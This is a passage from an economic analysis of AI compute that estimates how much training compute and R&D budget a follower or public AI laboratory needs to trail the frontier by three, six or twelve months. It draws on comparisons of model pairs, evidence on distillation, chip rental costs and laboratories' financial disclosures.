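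Shortening a long lag therefore takes a lot of extra compute. A follower with a twelve-month lag uses 8 percent of frontier compute. Halving the lag adds about 20 percentage points, while doubling it saves less than 8, because the follower can't save more than it was using. With a = 10 the ratio is greater, since halving the lag adds 13 points and doubling it saves 2.4.

For followers closer to the frontier, the gap between the compute added by halving the lag and the compute saved by doubling it shrinks and eventually reverses. With a = 3, halving a six-month lag adds 25 points to the compute needed, while doubling it saves 20. At three months, halving adds 20 points and doubling saves 25. A funder therefore saves the most from a single doubling by accepting a lag of six months instead of three. Accepting twelve months instead of six saves another 20 points, which leaves only 8 to save.

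## Comparing the calculation with real followers, and what copying saves them

In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model almost as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 173 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. For a 173-day lag, the formula gives a much smaller saving, a factor of 3 at a = 10 and 1.7 at a = 3.

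An elevenfold saving in 173 days equals an efficiency gain of about 170× a year. The best guess for a is 10, and even MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the source of Scher's figures, puts its central estimates at 16× to 60×. Either methods improve far faster than the published estimates, or followers have some advantage that doesn't depend on time. A funder needs to know which, because a faster rate would mean long lags take very little compute, while a fixed advantage would lower the compute for every lag by the same factor.

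### Five pairs of models

The table compares five models with earlier ones of similar capability, using Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates. The estimate for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is speculative. Epoch AI's Anson Ho made it by assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

| Later model | Earlier model | Months apart | ECI, later and earlier | Compute saving | Saving at a = 10 | Implied annual gain |
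|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 | 142.2, 142.0 | 8× | 1.8× | 4,000× |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Llama 3.1-405B | 5.1 | 133.1, 129.1 | 12× | 2.7× | 300× |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | o1 | 5.3 | 142.2, 142.8 | 10× | 2.8× | 180× |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 148.2, 150.0 | 11× | 3.0× | 170× |
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 12.4 | 122.5, 121.8 | 10× | 11× | 9× |

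The saving is about tenfold in every pair, whether the models are three months apart or twelve. If methods improved 170× a year, DeepSeek-R1 should have saved less than fourfold against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemma 2 should have saved 200-fold against GPT-4. A fixed advantage therefore fits these pairs better than very fast improvement in methods does. In the four short pairs, a factor of about 4 remains unexplained if methods improve tenfold a year (a = 10), and a factor of 6 to 7 if they improve threefold (a = 3).

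Five hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, and the pattern is partly a result of followers having less compute. They tend to have around a tenth of what the leaders have, so when one matches an earlier model, the saving is likely to be near tenfold. Surprisingly, DeepSeek and Moonshot achieved a tenfold saving in less than six months, although it should take a year at a = 10 and two years at a = 3.

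Newer pairs are hard to find because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training. CAISI put the model eight months behind the frontier, and eight months before its release OpenAI had just released GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, DeepSeek used about one-seventh of the compute, which is equivalent to an 18× reduction per year. DeepSeek itself estimated that the model trailed by three to six months on reasoning. That would imply a faster rate, but the compute used for the models it would then have matched is not public.

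### Errors in the compute estimates

Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and its most speculative estimates can be wrong by a factor of 31 either way. That range easily includes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 took. If OpenAI used that much, the saving would be threefold and the pair would fit a = 10. The Kimi pair alone is therefore not enough to show that the formula is wrong.

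The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B is much harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher with a twelfth of the compute, and Epoch AI rates both compute estimates as "confident", so an error large enough to remove the gap is unlikely.

Two biases make the savings look larger than they are. People tend to notice pairs with striking ratios, which are more likely when someone has overestimated the leader's compute. Estimates for followers can also leave out work that contributed to the model. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in V4. An estimate that multiplies the finished model's parameters by its pre-training tokens omits both steps.

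### Tuning and longer answers

Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 ECI points below GPT-5. At g = 4 and a = 10, effective compute grows 40-fold in the time the frontier takes to gain 14 points, so one point is worth about 30 percent more compute. At that rate, the unexplained factor of 3.8 between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is worth five points, and the lower score accounts for 1.8 of them. Tuning to benchmarks would account for the rest if it had raised Kimi K2.5's score by a little over three points.

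Tuning can't account for that much if a = 3. One point is then worth only 19 percent more compute, so Moonshot would have had to gain nine points from tuning, which is more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

The measured lag of Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but the list had no tests of cyber skills or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6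 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights short coding tasks and agents.

A follower can also make up for less training by having its model work longer on each answer. According to *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at the highest effort setting, typically using many more tokens than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models use on similar tests. This lowers the training compute needed for a given score, but users pay for the extra tokens every time they run the model. A public laboratory that serves a whole civil service would therefore lose some of its saving.

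### Laboratories that use compute well or badly

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 137.7. Twenty-five days later DeepSeek released an updated V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 137.2. GPT-4.5 therefore used about 115 times as much compute as V3. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, most of this gap must come from differences between the two laboratories, not progress over time. Benchmarks may also miss some of what a larger model does better.

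Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has a similar problem. It uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of them. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimates that a model with about 30 times as many total parameters as active ones gets a sixfold increase in effective compute. DeepSeek-V3 is less sparse than that, but its mixture-of-experts design could still account for much of its twelvefold saving in compute over Llama.

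Epoch AI notes that a laboratory with little compute has more to gain from a risky method that saves a lot of it, and loses less if a small training run fails. A leader whose run costs many times more may prefer a method it already trusts. One saving that a follower invented is DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another.

Followers don't necessarily improve their methods faster than leaders. Leaders can test ideas at a larger scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The biggest advances of recent years, such as modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Ho thinks laboratories with more compute probably innovate faster, if anything.

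*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture, training and data made Moonshot's scaling about 2.5 times more efficient than for Kimi K2, which the company had released a year earlier. A rate of 2.5× a year is close to a = 3 and far below 170×. It probably leaves out most of the gains from post-training, so the full rate was higher, but post-training seems unlikely to make up the difference.

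DeepSeek and Moonshot are also the followers that succeeded. scaling01 points out that studying the fastest-growing Chinese laboratories means studying the ones whose risky bets paid off. A new public laboratory might do as well, but it would be reckless to set its budget on that assumption.

### Copied methods

The formula already assumes that the follower has the leader's current methods when it trains its model. Copying is how the follower gets those methods, so it makes the formula's saving possible but can't explain a saving beyond it. Copying does save the follower from repeating the experiments the leader ran to find out what works.

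A follower can learn a method from a published paper or a new employee, or reconstruct it from scraps of public information. For example, an academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months, when Google DeepMind had so far described only the system's broad design. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to predict a protein's shape directly from related protein sequences, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. The team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published its full paper.

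RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of how well a predicted protein shape fits the real one, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Ho estimates that the academics who built RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and that DeepMind used 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. Because RoseTTAFold used about half the compute but got a worse result, it is not clear that copying saved compute, and Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. Copying mainly spared the academics years of uncertainty about which approach would work.

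Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and within about four months DeepSeek had released the first version of R1, which scored 139.9 on the ECI, between the preview's 136.0 and the full o1's 142.8. R1 took roughly a tenth of the compute that Ho guesses o1 used. Reasoning models may have spread quickly partly because developers knew the approach worked, which made it worth a large effort. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks.

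OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay was longer than the one measured from the announcement. The saving also depended partly on when reasoning arrived, and followers can't count on another technique like it arriving whenever they need one.

Copying hasn't let followers stop experimenting. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* nevertheless argues that catching up is cheaper than leading, and that this explains much of what Chinese laboratories achieve with little capital. Both can be true because a follower runs fewer failed experiments but still has to find out how a method behaves with its own data and chips.

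### Why knowledge also flows to the leaders

Copying helps a follower catch up only if the follower copies more than the leaders do. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also leave poorly equipped universities for the leading laboratories. Leaders read the academic literature, and anyone, including the leaders, can study the technical reports released with open-weight models.

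Published ideas about model design have recently spread quickly. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, traces several parts of Kimi K3 to DeepSeek, including its compressed attention and the way it shares work among experts. Moonshot then improved on some of them and released code for others to use. Another part of Kimi K3 grew out of academic work from late 2024, and by mid-2026 Alibaba and Nvidia were using related designs in their models.

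American laboratories also copy. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* reports that the American company Thinking Machines based the design of its model Inkling largely on DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI and Anthropic could use the same reports without telling anyone.

The exchange of methods favors leaders who keep their own secret. A laboratory that publishes everything, as many people would expect a public one to do, gives the leaders its methods on the day it releases a model and gets theirs months later. It could delay publication, but this would make it less useful to the researchers it was partly meant to serve.

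### What distillation saves

Distillation gives followers an advantage that leaders can't easily share, because leaders have no stronger outside model to learn from. In strict distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so most followers train on that.

DeepSeek tested distillation from its own model, R1, in January 2025. It had R1 write step-by-step solutions and then trained six smaller open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The table gives the results for the Qwen models on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

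| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

To reach the same scores, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The reduction varies so much between tests that one test isn't enough to judge distillation. Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it kept less than half on the other two tests.

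The teaching took very little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on them takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But the student already had to be a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen2.5-32B, the model the 32B student was built from, took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as its estimate for R1. Including that training, the distilled 32B model took as much compute as its teacher and performed worse. The 14B model took less than half as much compute as R1 and scored twelve percentage points lower on GPQA.

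The savings look smaller on broader sets of tests than on MATH. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The difference is larger on the ECI, where GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 145.6, a gap equal to nearly four months of progress at the frontier.

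Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for a model with broad abilities several-fold, but doubts that it cuts it tenfold. Fewer tokens and fewer parameters don't translate directly into fewer FLOP, and Ho calls the evidence patchy. A several-fold saving is about as large as the factor that the formula leaves unexplained, so distillation could account for much of that factor. Tuning or a leader's wasteful use of compute could too, and the five pairs don't show how much each contributes.

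Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission. How much this helped them is disputed. Interconnects attributes at most a small part of Kimi K3's performance to distillation, and *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation clearly contributed but explains far from all of it.

### Where distillation stops working

A very small model can't store all of its teacher's knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities, and OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts than its larger ones. A small distilled model can therefore save a lot of computing power for a ministry that needs one narrow skill, but it won't be enough for a laboratory that promises to match the frontier in general.

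Reasoning across many kinds of task also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes and failures. Copying a teacher's answers doesn't replace this. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, at three levels of reasoning effort in each of three areas, and then distilled them into one. A follower that distils its own teachers also needs the computing power to train them. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments in which a model can practise.

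The leaders decide what followers can distil. They can keep their best models to themselves, offer them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or make them refuse certain requests. One hypothesis in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* is that Kimi K3 was weak at cyber tasks because Moonshot had learned from Fable, which refuses them. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models are further behind in cyber capabilities than they are overall. A public laboratory that cares most about cyber defence may therefore get the least help from distillation in that area.

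Copying also creates a problem for a country that wants a fallback. If the American government cuts off access to American models, the laboratory can no longer train on their outputs, just when the country starts to depend on the laboratory's own model. That model would keep working, but staying at the same lag would take several times more compute. A funder could guard against this by collecting training data while access lasts, but the data would go out of date within months.

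### What a public laboratory may lawfully copy

Using published methods is mostly a question of skill, since anyone may build on them, patents aside. Training on a closed model's outputs can also break the provider's terms. The large American providers have generally barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, and a laboratory meant to match the frontier is a competitor on almost any reading. A private company may risk breaking such terms, but a public body that did so would expose its government to lawsuits and every other department to losing access to the provider's models. It should therefore assume that it cannot train on these outputs unless it negotiates a licence.

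Open-weight models are the realistic alternative. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 as having unrestricted weights, while some others, including Llama 3.1-405B, have usage restrictions. A laboratory would therefore have to check each teacher's licence. If it runs the teacher on its own computers, it can read the teacher's full probabilities, which makes strict distillation possible, and no provider can cut off its access.

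Thinking Machines did something like this with Inkling, a model released in July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for it. Inkling is a strong model, but Interconnects doesn't put it in the same class as Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a day after Inkling's release.

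However, the best open-weight teachers have trailed the public frontier by about four to six months, and a follower needs perhaps another three to train its own model. A laboratory that relied on such teachers would therefore finish about seven to nine months behind. It could narrow that gap with its own reinforcement learning, since a student can surpass its teacher, but that takes compute. Lawful distillation thus helps a laboratory that aims to stay twelve months behind, but is much less help at six months. At three months, no open-weight teacher is likely to be good enough.

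A country could also skip most of the training and adapt an open-weight model, as the coding company Cursor did when it used Kimi to help build its own agent. If the country only wants a modest fallback, this takes far less computing power than any amount the formula gives. But the lag would depend on whether foreign companies keep releasing their best models, and those companies change their minds. Meta went from championing open models in 2024 to planning a closed flagship. Alibaba long kept its largest models closed, then announced in July 2026 that it would release one openly.

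### A lower level of compute, but the same growth

Suppose that distillation and careful engineering together divide a follower's compute by four. With g = 4 and a = 3, a laboratory six months behind the frontier would need 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2027 instead of 6.9 × 10²⁶. A year later, it would need 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10²⁷. The requirement grows fourfold a year with or without the saving, so the saving delays each increase by exactly one year.

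The same saving could shorten the lag instead. A laboratory that kept its compute unchanged would move 6.7 months closer to the frontier at a = 3, or 4.5 months at a = 10. It would then need to quadruple its compute every year to stay there.

Copying alone would cancel this growth only if it cut the follower's compute fourfold in the first year, 16-fold in the second and 64-fold in the third. Ho doubts that distillation saves even tenfold, and the saving applies only once to each model. The saving can also shrink. If leaders withheld their best models and a fourfold saving disappeared within a year, the follower's compute would have to grow 16-fold that year, instead of fourfold, to keep the same lag.

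DeepSeek's record in 2025 is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, its ECI score rose from 133.1 to 146.5, about as fast as the frontier, while its training compute rose by only about a quarter. But reasoning models spread that year, and DeepSeek's compute could stay almost flat because compute growth at the frontier had paused too.

The pause ended for the followers too. DeepSeek V4 Pro took more than twice as much compute as V3.2, which DeepSeek had released less than five months earlier. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion active parameters, twice as many as V4 Pro. Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it trained K3 on, but if it used as many as DeepSeek, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 a year earlier.

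According to genaiassembling's account of Moonshot's technical report, open-weight developers had spent two years refining the post-training of models that stayed about the same size. Moonshot argued that if this continued, these developers would end up level with one another and further behind the best closed models, so pre-training had to grow as well.

For planning, a funder can treat a fourfold saving as the favorable case at a = 3. Applying it at a = 10 would partly double-count the benefit of copying, because the least-compute estimates behind that value already include models whose developers copied and distilled. A new laboratory will also probably be less efficient than DeepSeek or Moonshot at first. If it needs twice as much compute as an experienced laboratory for the same result, a fourfold saving falls to twofold.

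## Converting training compute into a laboratory's annual budget

Cloud companies rent out computing power by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, so pricing a single training run is mostly a matter of converting FLOP into chip-hours. A laboratory's annual budget is harder to estimate because most of its computing power goes to things other than the final training run.

### The price of one training run

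Denain and Wu price a run with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600 seconds), so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 936 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.9 billion. To finish in six months, a laboratory would have to rent about 214,000 H100s.

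The table shows the cost of the same run under other assumptions.

| Chips, utilisation and rent | Cost of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s, 30%, $2 an hour | $1.9 billion |
| H100s, 15%, $2 an hour | $3.7 billion |
| H100s, 10%, $2 an hour | $5.6 billion |
| H100s, 30%, $1.50 an hour | $1.4 billion |
| H100s, 30%, $3 an hour | $2.8 billion |
| Grace Blackwell GPUs, 30%, $4 an hour | $1.5 billion |

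Denain and Wu assume rents of $1.50 to $3 and, for pre-training, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent. The total is $1.2 billion with the lowest rent and highest utilisation, and $5.6 billion with the highest rent and lowest utilisation.

The 10 percent row accounts for reinforcement learning, which keeps the chips less busy than pre-training does because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. Denain and Wu give the utilisation for this stage as 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If half of a run's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation and the other half ran at 30 percent, the run would cost twice as much as the formula gives for 30 percent throughout. As post-training grows, a budget that applies pre-training utilisation to the whole run will underestimate the cost by more.

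Newer chips save money only if their rent rises proportionally less than their speed. A Grace Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at equal utilisation it is cheaper for the same work if it rents for less than $5 an hour. The $4 in the table is an illustration, not a market price. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, would also cut the cost by about a third if utilisation stayed the same.

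The cost of building and running a data centre offers a rough check on the $2 rent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or about 0.92 million per gigawatt. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, an H100-equivalent costs about $1.06 an hour, including operating costs. The other 94 cents would have to cover interest, idle chips and the owner's profit, so $2 looks reasonable for a long contract. A laboratory that needs chips at short notice would probably pay more.

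### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Training GPT-6 Astra took 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have cost about $2.2 billion at $2 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of the difference goes to serving users, but R&D also uses far more compute than the final training runs.

Denain and Wu compared final runs with all R&D compute spending at three companies.

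| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute, Z.ai about seven, and MiniMax between three and four.

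MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each company's released models and priced it with the formula above. They counted models released up to a quarter after the spending period, since a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rent and any undisclosed training compute.

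The MiniMax figure is the least certain. It depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 24 percent. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind Hailuo from total R&D spending. It is also doubtful that the $141 million total covers a full twelve months. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over twelve months, and the share for final runs was below 22.6 percent.

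Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosure covers computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns.

All three figures are shares of spending, which is the right measure for a budget, rather than shares of FLOP. The two measures differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, as jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17 percent of its R&D FLOP but only 9.6 percent of the spending.

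### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

If a follower can skip experiments that the leaders have already run, final training runs should take a higher share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does, because its share of 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is similar to Z.ai's, so it remains unclear whether followers can skip those experiments.

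A follower's R&D compute budget depends on the share it puts into final training runs. Suppose its final run costs $650 million. Its total R&D compute would cost $6.8 billion at OpenAI's share and $2.9 billion at MiniMax's. If it could put half of its R&D compute into final runs, the total would be only $1.3 billion, but none of the three companies came close to that share.

Hiring more researchers is an expensive substitute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

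(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With a tenth of the compute and the same staff, the laboratory would progress at about 35 percent of its former rate. It would need 6.6 times as many researchers to keep the former rate. The model's exponents are a guess. The model describes finding new methods, not copying them, so it applies only to what the follower has to work out for itself.

A new public laboratory should plan on a share between 10 and 20 percent. The share may well be lower in the first year, because a new team has to learn what an experienced one already knows.

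### Staff, data and serving users

Epoch AI has also broken down the total costs of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports in late 2025. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
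|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference (running models for users) | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

R&D compute was the largest expense at Anthropic (42 percent of costs), MiniMax (45 percent) and Z.ai (59 percent).

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published in October 2026 and updated in November, gives some support to the reported figures. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company took in $4.585 billion in 2025 and spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. If Epoch AI's full-year total of $6.8 billion is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That fits with the little over $3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026.

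Staff costs equaled 34 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 39 percent at Z.ai. All costs other than compute equaled 66 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai, 71 percent at Anthropic and 94 percent at MiniMax.

Anthropic's ratio of non-compute costs to R&D compute doesn't appear to have fallen as the company grew, even though ten times as many chips don't require ten times as many people. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating margin of 15 percent on revenue of $17.0 billion, leaving out share-based pay and charitable charges. Its costs were therefore about $14.4 billion, of which $9.9 billion was compute. If two thirds of the compute went to R&D, the remaining $4.5 billion of costs was equal to 69 percent of R&D compute, almost the same as in 2025. Part of that $4.5 billion was the cost of selling to a fast-growing number of customers, which a public laboratory wouldn't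 have.

Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list data separately. It counts the compute for generating synthetic data as R&D compute, and presumably includes purchased data in other costs. MiniMax's other costs were $86 million over nine months, so it can't have spent more than that on purchased data, whereas the leaders spend billions a year on data and practice tasks. A public laboratory that can't lawfully train on closed models' outputs may have to spend more on data than MiniMax did.

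### What a public laboratory could leave out

A laboratory can most easily drop marketing, sales and products unrelated to its purpose. A laboratory that exists to give ministries a fallback doesn't need a video generator, although MiniMax earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from its own, Hailuo.

A public laboratory could also reduce its total budget by not serving the general public, but this could increase the subsidy it needs, because without customers the state would have to pay for everything. All three companies earned more from customers than they spent on inference, with a difference of $1.8 billion for Anthropic in 2025, $15 million for MiniMax and $18 million for Z.ai.

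A laboratory also cannot drop inference altogether. It has to run its models to train them by reinforcement learning and to test them before release, and both uses count as R&D compute. If the laboratory is meant as a fallback, it also has to be able to serve users on the day the country loses access to foreign models. It could switch its training chips to serving users in an emergency, which would save the cost of keeping chips in reserve. But training would stop while it did so, and three months of emergency service could leave it about three months further behind.

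A public laboratory also needs experiments, data and good researchers. Public pay scales make the researchers particularly hard to hire. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and a public laboratory that wants the same people would have to offer cash instead or accept that some will go elsewhere.

A laboratory that cut everything except staff and R&D compute would therefore spend about 1.4 times its R&D compute budget. One whose other costs resembled Anthropic's or Z.ai's would spend about 1.7 times as much.

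### The 2026 budget, calculated from OpenAI's spending

A top-down estimate of the budget for a given lag multiplies a leader's total spending on R&D compute by the follower's fraction. Epoch AI found a roughly even split between R&D and inference for 2025. If the same split holds in 2026, OpenAI's planned $50 billion for that year would include about $25 billion for R&D.

With g = 4, the compute fraction is 40–54 percent for a lag of three months, 16–29 percent for six months and 2.5–8 percent for twelve months. The low end of each range assumes a = 10 and the high end assumes a = 3. Applied to $25 billion, these fractions give R&D compute budgets of $10–13 billion, $4–7 billion and $0.6–2.1 billion. With g = 5, the budgets are slightly lower, at roughly $9–13 billion, $3.5–6.5 billion and $0.5–1.7 billion.

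OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 are consistent with the $50 billion plan. The plan is roughly triple the company's 2025 compute budget, so that budget was about $17 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, cites reported accounts that put OpenAI's total 2025 costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The match is only approximate, because OpenAI also rents compute from other companies and may pay Microsoft for other things.

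The even split is less certain. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If OpenAI's split were closer to Anthropic's, with two thirds going to R&D, every budget would rise by a third. Starting from Anthropic's spending instead of OpenAI's would lower every budget by about a quarter. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026 and would reach $28.7 billion for the year if the last quarter only matched the third, and two thirds of that is $19 billion.

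Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute. If they did, a funder would no longer have to guess the allocation.

### The 2026 budget, calculated from the final run

The estimate from below starts with the price of the follower's final run. Astra's compute would cost about $2.2 billion to rent, so with g = 4 a follower's run would cost $0.9–1.2 billion for a lag of three months, $360–650 million for six and $56–190 million for twelve. Dividing this cost by the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs gives the total R&D compute budget. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars, and the lower figure in each range assumes a = 10 and the higher one a = 3.

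| Lag | From OpenAI's spending | From the final run, at OpenAI's share (9.6%) | From the final run, at MiniMax's share (22.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.9–13.4 | 9.3–12.6 | 4.0–5.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0–7.2 | 3.7–6.8 | 1.6–2.9 |
| 12 months | 0.6–2.1 | 0.6–2.0 | 0.2–0.8 |

At OpenAI's share, the two methods agree within about 6 percent because Astra's estimated price is 9 percent of $25 billion, close to the 2024 share of 9.6 percent. This agreement is partly luck, since the estimate of Astra's training compute could be too high by a factor of two or too low by a factor of 1.7, and the rent is also uncertain.

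At MiniMax's share, the estimate from below is about two fifths of the estimate from above, which is based on OpenAI's spending. The gap would be smaller for a laboratory that released more than one model a year, because Denain and Wu's shares cover all of a company's final runs, while the calculation prices only one. With g = 4, three runs at four-month intervals, each large enough for the frontier at its date, take about twice as much compute as the last run alone. At MiniMax's share, a six-month lag would then cost $3.2–5.8 billion, not far below the estimate from above. The laboratory could save some of this by giving an existing model more post-training instead of training a new one from scratch each time.

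The rest of the difference arises because OpenAI uses some of its R&D compute for basic research and for models it never releases, and a follower doesn't need a proportional share of those. The estimate from above therefore better suits a laboratory that wants to develop its own methods, while MiniMax's share better suits one that mostly applies other people's.

### Why real followers spend less

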